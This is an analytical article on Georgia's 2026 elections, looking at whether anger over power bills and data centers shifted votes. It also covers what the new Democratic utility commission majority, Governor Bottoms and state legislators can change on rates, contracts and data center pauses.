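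Ossoff's gains were even across the state. He improved on Kamala Harris's 2024 margin in all 159 counties (Minshew 2026, *Jon Ossoff's victory by precinct and neighborhood*). Of the 2,529 precincts with at least 100 votes in both elections, only four moved toward Republicans, none by more than 3 points. Ossoff won 12 counties that Trump had carried, including Fayette, Houston, Spalding and Lowndes.

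Data centers are concentrated in certain places, so local anger about them can't explain a shift that happened nearly everywhere. Anger about bills is harder to rule out as a cause, because Georgia Power has customers throughout the state and people outside its territory also hear about its rates.

The size of the shift varied a lot by county. In Quitman County, in the southwest, the Republican lead shrank from 15 points to 9. In Whitfield County, in the northwest, it shrank from 44 points to 13, the largest swing in Georgia. Whitfield includes Dalton's large data center site, but one county is weak evidence that data centers changed votes. Whitfield also has a large Latino population and an economy built around carpet factories, so its voters may have had different reasons to move.

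A proper test would use PSC results instead of Senate results. Researchers could match precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts elsewhere and compare how far Hubbard and Edwards ran ahead of Bottoms in each group. They could do the same with precincts on either side of a boundary between Georgia Power and a cooperative. If bills changed votes, the PSC candidates should have run further ahead of Bottoms where the commission sets people's rates. Voters like Ford would make the difference less clear but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

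Ballot images could also help. In a review of about 4 million ballots from 156 counties, nearly one in ten Jackson voters also voted for Ossoff, but Democrats had enough support to win without them (Bluestein and Minshew, 2026, *Georgia still has split-ticket voters. But they didn’t decide the election*).

The statewide totals give a minimum for split tickets in the PSC races. Hubbard received 66,953 more votes than Bottoms, so at least that many of his supporters did not vote for her. Edwards received 26,044 more than Bottoms, and Ossoff 195,141 more.

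| Candidate | Votes | Lead over Bottoms |
|---|---|---|
| Ossoff | 2,469,059 | 195,141 |
| Hubbard | 2,340,871 | 66,953 |
| Edwards | 2,299,962 | 26,044 |

The real numbers of split tickets must be higher, since some people voted for Bottoms and against Hubbard or Edwards. Many of Hubbard's extra voters may also have supported Ossoff, McLaurin and other Democrats, which would suggest a dislike of Bottoms more than an interest in power bills. Someone who chose Republicans for everything except the PSC would be a much clearer case of voting on power bills. The ballot images could show how many people voted this way.

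They would still miss one important group, longtime Republicans who became so angry about a data center that they voted for every Democrat. A ballot doesn't show how the person voted in earlier elections, so these voters would look exactly like lifelong Democrats.

### Utility commission races in other states

Races for utility regulator suddenly became expensive in other states as well as Georgia. They drew millions in outside spending, and Democrats won some of them in Republican states, according to *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026).

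Those victories make it less likely that Georgia's result came only from Fitz Johnson's weaknesses or Edwards's campaign. They don't show whether high power prices or an unpopular president better explains the result, because other states had both. Comparing Democrats on the same ballot is again more useful. If candidates for utility commissions in several states regularly outperformed their party's other candidates by more than Hubbard did, bills would be a likely reason. Outside groups complicate even that comparison, because they tend to spend where they already expect to have a chance.

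### How large the effect would have to be

Most of Georgia's statewide results were too lopsided for a small effect to have changed them. Juhan-Arnold won the closest race, for agriculture commissioner, by 7.7 points. Almost 4% of all voters would have had to switch from Juhan-Arnold to the other candidate to reverse that result.

The October poll allows a rough estimate of what that would take. Suppose half of Georgia's voters would normally vote Republican and 47% of them oppose more data centers. These opponents would make up 23.5% of the electorate. If one in twenty of them voted Democratic because of the issue, the Democratic share of the vote would rise by about 1.2 points. That would be a substantial effect for a single issue and could have decided several of Georgia's recent elections for president or senator, but it would not have changed any statewide winner in 2026.

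| Share of Republican opponents who switch | Gain for Democrats | Enough to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.2 points | No statewide race |
| 1 in 6 | 3.9 points | Agriculture commissioner |
| 1 in 4 | 5.9 points | Edwards's race, and with it control of the PSC |

The estimate leaves out independents, as well as Democrats who voted only because they were angry about their bills. If it included them, fewer Republicans would have needed to switch. But for bills and data centers to have won Edwards the race, they would have to account for more than 5 of her 55 percentage points. She did no better than Democrats running for other open seats, so the issue would also have had to help the Democratic candidates for attorney general and secretary of state about as much as it helped her.

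A much smaller effect could have mattered in the legislature. Democrats won the state House by two seats, and the average district had about 23,000 voters. In a close district, a few hundred people who changed their votes over a proposed data center could have decided the race.

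## What the new officeholders can change

The Democrats who won in November will have only partial control over power bills and data centers. The freeze on base rates lasts through 2028, and cities and counties make most decisions about where data centers can go. Experts expect the new PSC majority to adopt tougher rules for large power users, but think legal limits and slow energy planning could weaken their effect at first, according to Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers*.

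Kristin Phillips, who studies the PSC and household energy costs at Emory University, thinks the commission's decisions will change well before bills do. "We may not be able to expect immediate effects on our wallets," she said in the Fortune report. Peter Hubbard has also tried to lower expectations. He said affordability will take a "whole of government approach," according to 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026).

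### When the PSC can change bills

Hubbard, Alicia Johnson and Shelia Edwards will have three of the five votes from January 2027. Their majority should last through the next rate case, because Republicans Jason Shaw and Lauren "Bubba" McDonald hold the two seats on the ballot in 2028.

| Date | Event | What the commissioners can affect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Democrats take the majority | Rules and contracts for new large customers |
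| May 2028 | Period behind the current fuel rate ends | Fuel charges |
| 2028 | Next long-range plan | Future power plants |
| 2028 | Next base-rate case | Base rates from 2029 |

One of Hubbard's first priorities is an affordability docket, a series of hearings on why bills are high and how customers could save money. The hearings could reveal figures that Georgia Power has kept private, such as how much of the new plants' cost it assigns to data centers. They are less likely to lead to a quick cut in bills, because fuel and Plant Vogtle caused most of the recent increases, and Hubbard told 95.5 WSB that the majority can't undo Plant Vogtle.

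Even if the commissioners found a legal way to open a rate case early, doing so could backfire. Georgia Power had forecast that its revenue would fall about $2.6 billion short during the freeze, so it would probably use an early case to ask for more money.

Fuel charges could change sooner. The PSC's hearing on how much of large customers' payments should go toward fuel is due to finish by December 2026, so the outgoing Republican majority may decide that question. But the new commissioners will set the next fuel rate, and they can reconsider whether data centers pay enough.

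Their greatest power over bills comes in the 2028 rate case, when they set Georgia Power's allowed profit and divide its costs among customers. As an invented example, suppose shareholders have $20 billion invested in a utility's plants and lines. Cutting their allowed return from 10.5% to 9.5% would save customers $200 million a year, before taxes:

*$20 billion × (10.5% − 9.5%) = $200 million*

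If 2.5 million households received half of that, each would save about $3.30 a month. A court could overturn a much deeper cut, because the commissioners must let the utility earn a return comparable to that of similar businesses. Such a cut could also raise the utility's borrowing costs, which customers would eventually pay.

### Plants the PSC has already approved

In February 2026, Hubbard and Johnson lost a vote to reconsider the 9,900 MW expansion. With Edwards, they would have enough votes to win, but canceling plants is harder now.

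State law protects most of what Georgia Power spends on an approved plant, even if demand is weak. Canceling a plant therefore saves only the money the company has not yet spent. If the commissioners canceled a $2 billion plant after Georgia Power had spent $500 million, customers might avoid up to $1.5 billion. If they waited until it had spent $1.6 billion, customers would avoid at most $400 million and could still owe the rest for a plant that was never finished. Georgia Power would also need another source of power for any data centers it had already agreed to serve.

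The lawsuit that environmental groups filed in March 2026 could lead a court to send the approval back to the PSC. The new majority would then decide the case again with more evidence about demand. But that evidence would include OpenAI's 3,200 MW contract, so it might support the original decision.

The new majority has much more power over plants that Georgia Power has not yet proposed. The Democratic commissioners plan to challenge the company's gas expansion, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*. Swartz also expects disputes over cleaner energy and possibly more nuclear power.

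The commissioners could reduce the need for new plants by getting data centers to use less power when demand is highest. The December 2025 approval required Georgia Power to discuss this with its large customers and recommend programs to the PSC within 120 days, according to Perkins Coie. OpenAI has since agreed to cut its use on request. The new majority could press for similar terms in other contracts.

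### Contracts and secrecy

The commissioners can't raise the minimum bill in a contract that a data center has already signed. They have more freedom with future contracts, because the PSC wrote the 2025 rule on large customers and three commissioners can presumably amend it. They could require a public vote on the biggest contracts or set a minimum contract length. Environmental groups asked for both in the OpenAI case.

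Hubbard wants data centers to cover their "incremental costs," the costs added by serving them. Georgia Power says they already do. In AJC's *Georgia voters rejected high utility bills and data center risk shifting* (2026), Hubbard argued that even if the company assigns those costs to data centers, it can still spread the long-term risk to everyone through complicated rates. This main point is sound, because a gas plant can outlast the contract that justified building it. Regulators set the return Georgia Power is allowed to earn on its investments, but the company can earn less, so Hubbard overstates when he calls that return "guaranteed."

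The most useful early step the new majority could take is to decide how to calculate these costs itself, instead of leaving the method to Georgia Power.

More disclosure may be one of the easier changes. The commissioners could press Georgia Power to add yearly totals of revenue and costs to the reports it has already agreed to publish. Getting whole contracts published would be harder, since Georgia Power and its customers could argue in court that the terms are trade secrets.

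Tougher terms could also drive some data centers to other suppliers. Georgia law generally lets large new customers choose who sells them power, so a developer who disliked the PSC's rules could try a cooperative or a city utility. Georgia Power's customers would then avoid the risk of paying for plants built for that data center, but they would lose any surplus it paid. The commissioners would not control the data center's rates elsewhere.

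Democrats on the commission may not always vote together. Johnson sounded more satisfied than Hubbard with the final OpenAI contract. If Shaw and McDonald support a contract, Johnson's vote could be enough to approve it.

The day after the election, a newly elected commissioner called for a pause on new data centers, according to WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The commissioner was presumably Edwards, since Hubbard was already on the commission. The PSC can't stop a company from building, but it could slow some projects by rejecting their electricity contracts or the power plants they need.

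### Georgia Power's response

Georgia Power congratulated both winners and said it looked forward to working with them. Chris Womack, who runs its parent company, told investors he was confident the utility could address the new commissioners' concerns about affordability.

His confidence is reasonable for the next two years, because the freeze and the approved plants leave the new majority few ways to change the company's plans. It is less clearly justified for 2028, when Georgia Power will need three votes for its new base rates, at least one of them from a Democrat, and will have to show that data centers have provided the benefits it promised.

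### Whether Bottoms can order a pause

Keisha Lance Bottoms told a meeting of state legislators in Athens on December 6 that she would issue an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and ask lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption. She did not mention the construction pause she had campaigned on, though her aides say she is still committed to it (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*).

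The order is likely to be one of Bottoms's first decisions on data centers, but it may not affect the biggest incentive, the sales tax exemption. That exemption is in state law, so the legislature would have to end it. She has more control over the grants and other offers that state agencies make to recruit companies. Local authorities negotiate many of the property tax breaks, and those would probably continue.

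A statewide construction pause would be harder to impose. Local governments handle much of the zoning and permitting, and developers who already have approvals and have spent heavily could challenge an order stopping their projects. After the election, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland questioned whether Bottoms could impose a statewide pause by executive action alone. Bluestein and colleagues report that the firm's lawyers thought a temporary or narrower pause was possible, particularly with the legislature's support.

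The state could impose a narrower pause through permits it issues itself, such as air permits for large groups of backup generators. An agency would still need a legal reason to delay an application, and projects that already had their permits could continue. Such a pause would be much weaker than the one many voters probably had in mind.

Other states' approaches would only partly work in Georgia. Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals in Texas, but governors there appoint the regulators who oversee the state's main grid. Georgia voters elect the PSC, so Bottoms can ask it for help but can't order it to act.

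New York became the first state to impose a statewide data center pause, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced bills for one. Maine's legislature passed a temporary freeze on approvals for data centers using more than 20 MW, but the governor vetoed it, according to the firm's *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*. In Georgia, by contrast, the governor wants a pause but the Senate may not pass one.

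Governor Brian Kemp warned in late November that if Georgia and the United States paused data centers, "we'd probably be in a recession" (Hansen, 2026, *Kemp says he's running through the tape*). Data center construction supports Georgia's building industry and the national stock market. But Kemp was describing a nationwide pause, so his warning is weak evidence about what would happen if only Georgia stopped. Developers could move some projects to other states, which would hurt Georgia more than the country.

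Local governments can act sooner than Bottoms. By April 2026, more than a dozen Georgia counties and cities including Roswell and LaGrange had adopted data center pauses, according to Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026). Coweta County voters will soon vote on Project Sail, one of the state's largest proposed data centers. A statewide pause would therefore matter most where local officials still want data centers.

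### The history of Senate Bill 34

Legislators could do more for household bills by limiting how the PSC divides costs. Senate Bill 34, introduced in 2025 by Republican Chuck Hufstetler, would have required utilities to charge data centers for costs "substantially related to" serving them. The Senate's utilities committee approved it after hours of testimony in which almost everyone agreed that data centers should pay their share, according to the AJC. The bill then died in the Rules Committee, which Republican Matt Brass chaired.

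Brass, who voted against the bill, thought lawmakers should not give the PSC authority over rates and then overrule its decisions. Georgia Power and data center groups argued that the commission's new rule on large customers already protected everyone else. Tom Bond, the PSC's director of utilities, told lawmakers that the commission agreed with the bill "philosophically" but worried that putting the requirement into law would take away flexibility.

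Robert Baker, who served 18 years as a commissioner, replied that the PSC's rule "provides no guaranteed protection for ratepayers." He was right that the rule left the most important terms to Georgia Power. But Bond's concern was also reasonable, since regulators may need to change how they calculate a data center's costs as they learn more.

Senate Bill 34 would have given households a stronger legal claim, but its wording would also have left commissioners and judges to decide how much of each gas plant the bill covered. A substation built for one data center is clearly "substantially related" to serving it. A gas plant that feeds the whole grid is harder to classify, and such plants account for much of the money in dispute.

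Georgia Power lobbied hard against the bill. Greg Dolezal, a Republican senator who voted for it in committee, told the company that more of its lobbyists had contacted him in the past week asking him not to pass it. The AJC found that the Georgia Power employees' political action committee had given about $429,000 to campaigns since 2022. Brass had accepted $7,500 from the company, and Steve Gooch, then the Senate majority leader, more than $8,000.

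Brass said the donations had "nothing to do with the way I vote." The amounts are small for experienced politicians, and Brass later supported ending the data center tax exemption for new projects, so the donations don't explain his vote very well. Georgia Power's lobbyists and its expertise on rates may have mattered more.

Hufstetler tried again in 2026. Some lawmakers wanted to write the PSC's existing rules into law, but he called that language "extremely weak," according to Newsday. Burt Jones and other Republican leaders adjourned the Senate before Hufstetler and the Democrats could strengthen it.

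### Whether a similar bill could pass in 2027

Senate Bill 34 expired with the old legislature, so lawmakers would have to reintroduce it in the session that opens on January 11. The political obstacles are now smaller. Kemp never said whether he would sign the bill, while Bottoms has promised to protect ratepayers. Democrats will also control the House, where Carolyn Hugley is likely to become speaker.

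The Senate is the main obstacle. Republicans will have 29 seats and Democrats 27. Murphy (2026), in *OK, Democrats, now what?*, points out that a single defection would cost Republicans their majority on a vote. But that would not be enough to pass a Democratic bill, because the state constitution requires a majority of all 56 seats:

*27 Democrats + 2 Republicans = 29 votes*

Two Republican votes seem possible, since a Republican introduced Senate Bill 34 and a committee of the Republican-controlled Senate approved it. But Dolezal, who voted for it in committee, will not be in the new Senate because he ran for lieutenant governor and lost. Getting the bill to a vote may be harder. Josh McLaurin, the incoming Democratic lieutenant governor, will preside over the Senate, but Republicans could limit his powers (Bunch, 2026, *Incoming Georgia lieutenant governor Josh McLaurin faces Senate power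 struggle*). The majority has weakened the office twice before, as Bunch (2026) explained before the election in *Georgia has a powerful lieutenant governor. Will it stay that way?* The Senate's decision on its own rules, one of its first in January, could therefore greatly affect data center bills.

The election also changes the argument over whether to leave data center costs to the PSC, because a commission that was Republican in 2025 will be Democratic in 2027. Some Republicans may now prefer a law with precise limits. Democrats may feel less need for one, since their commissioners could adopt similar protections themselves, but a law would be harder for a future commission to undo.

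A compromise might look like the Texas law that Brass was studying in 2025, which requires very large customers to help pay for the infrastructure they use and lets grid managers cut off those customers' power in emergencies. A similar law in Georgia could appeal to Republicans who worry about blackouts as well as bills. If it required large customers to pay only part of the cost, it would protect households less than Senate Bill 34 would.

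### Other bills that failed in 2026

A statewide pause on data centers has fared worse in the legislature. State Representative Ruwa Romman, a Democrat, proposed one in House Bill 1012 so that officials could study how much water and power data centers actually use and how they affect the economy, according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers* (2026). Her bill and a separate proposal from Representative Derrick Jackson, also a Democrat, both failed, and Newsday reported that lawmakers never seriously considered a pause. Romman's bill could probably get a hearing in a Democratic House, but it would still need votes from at least two Republican senators.

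Ending the sales tax exemption for new projects looks more achievable. The Senate has already passed a bill to do that, and a Democratic House and a governor who wants repeal would remove the two obstacles that stopped earlier attempts. Some Republican senators may be less willing to support repeal now that it would be a victory for Bottoms. The data center industry will also object. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said the 2026 tax bills would have "signaled that Georgia is closed for business."

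Repeal would not directly lower power bills, because the exemption covers equipment and not electricity rates. It could slow some construction, though most projects would probably continue. Unless lawmakers also deal with the separate computer equipment exemption that Tagami described, many data centers could keep much of their tax break until it expires.

Two smaller proposals that failed in 2026 could help the PSC do its job. One would make data centers disclose how much water and electricity they use, and the other would restore the state's consumer advocate for utility cases. The advocate would be most useful if lawmakers restored the office in 2027, so it had time to hire experts before the 2028 rate case.

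Bottoms may have other priorities. At her first news conference after the election, she talked about grocery taxes, Medicaid, education and the cost of living. She has since made data center tax breaks part of her plans. But she will need support from Republican senators for much of that agenda and may not want to use all her influence on one industry.

### Washington and Wall Street

The federal government has so far relied mainly on companies' promises. In March 2026 President Trump signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment by the largest data center companies, according to McGuireWoods (2026). The U.S. House later passed a Ratepayer Protection Act, but Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it in September because he thought it lacked a real way to make data centers pay. His stricter alternative also met opposition, according to WTKS's *Democrat Blocks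 Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on new data centers. Democrats will control Congress from January, but not all of them support a pause, and Trump could veto it. Developers couldn't avoid a federal pause by moving to another state, though Georgia Power's customers could still have to pay for power plants the company had already started building.

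Investors could slow construction more quickly than any of these officials. Developers have borrowed heavily to build data centers, and by November investors seemed anxious about that debt and about AI companies, according to Hansen. If lenders charged higher interest or demanded more reliable income, developers might cancel projects that already had land, permits and a power contract.

Residents near a proposed data center might welcome that, but it could raise household bills. Georgia Power needs revenue from data centers to help pay for its new plants, and it may collect less in exit payments if a customer goes bankrupt without enough collateral. The company's promises would protect households from some of the losses, and the new commissioners would have to decide who pays the rest.
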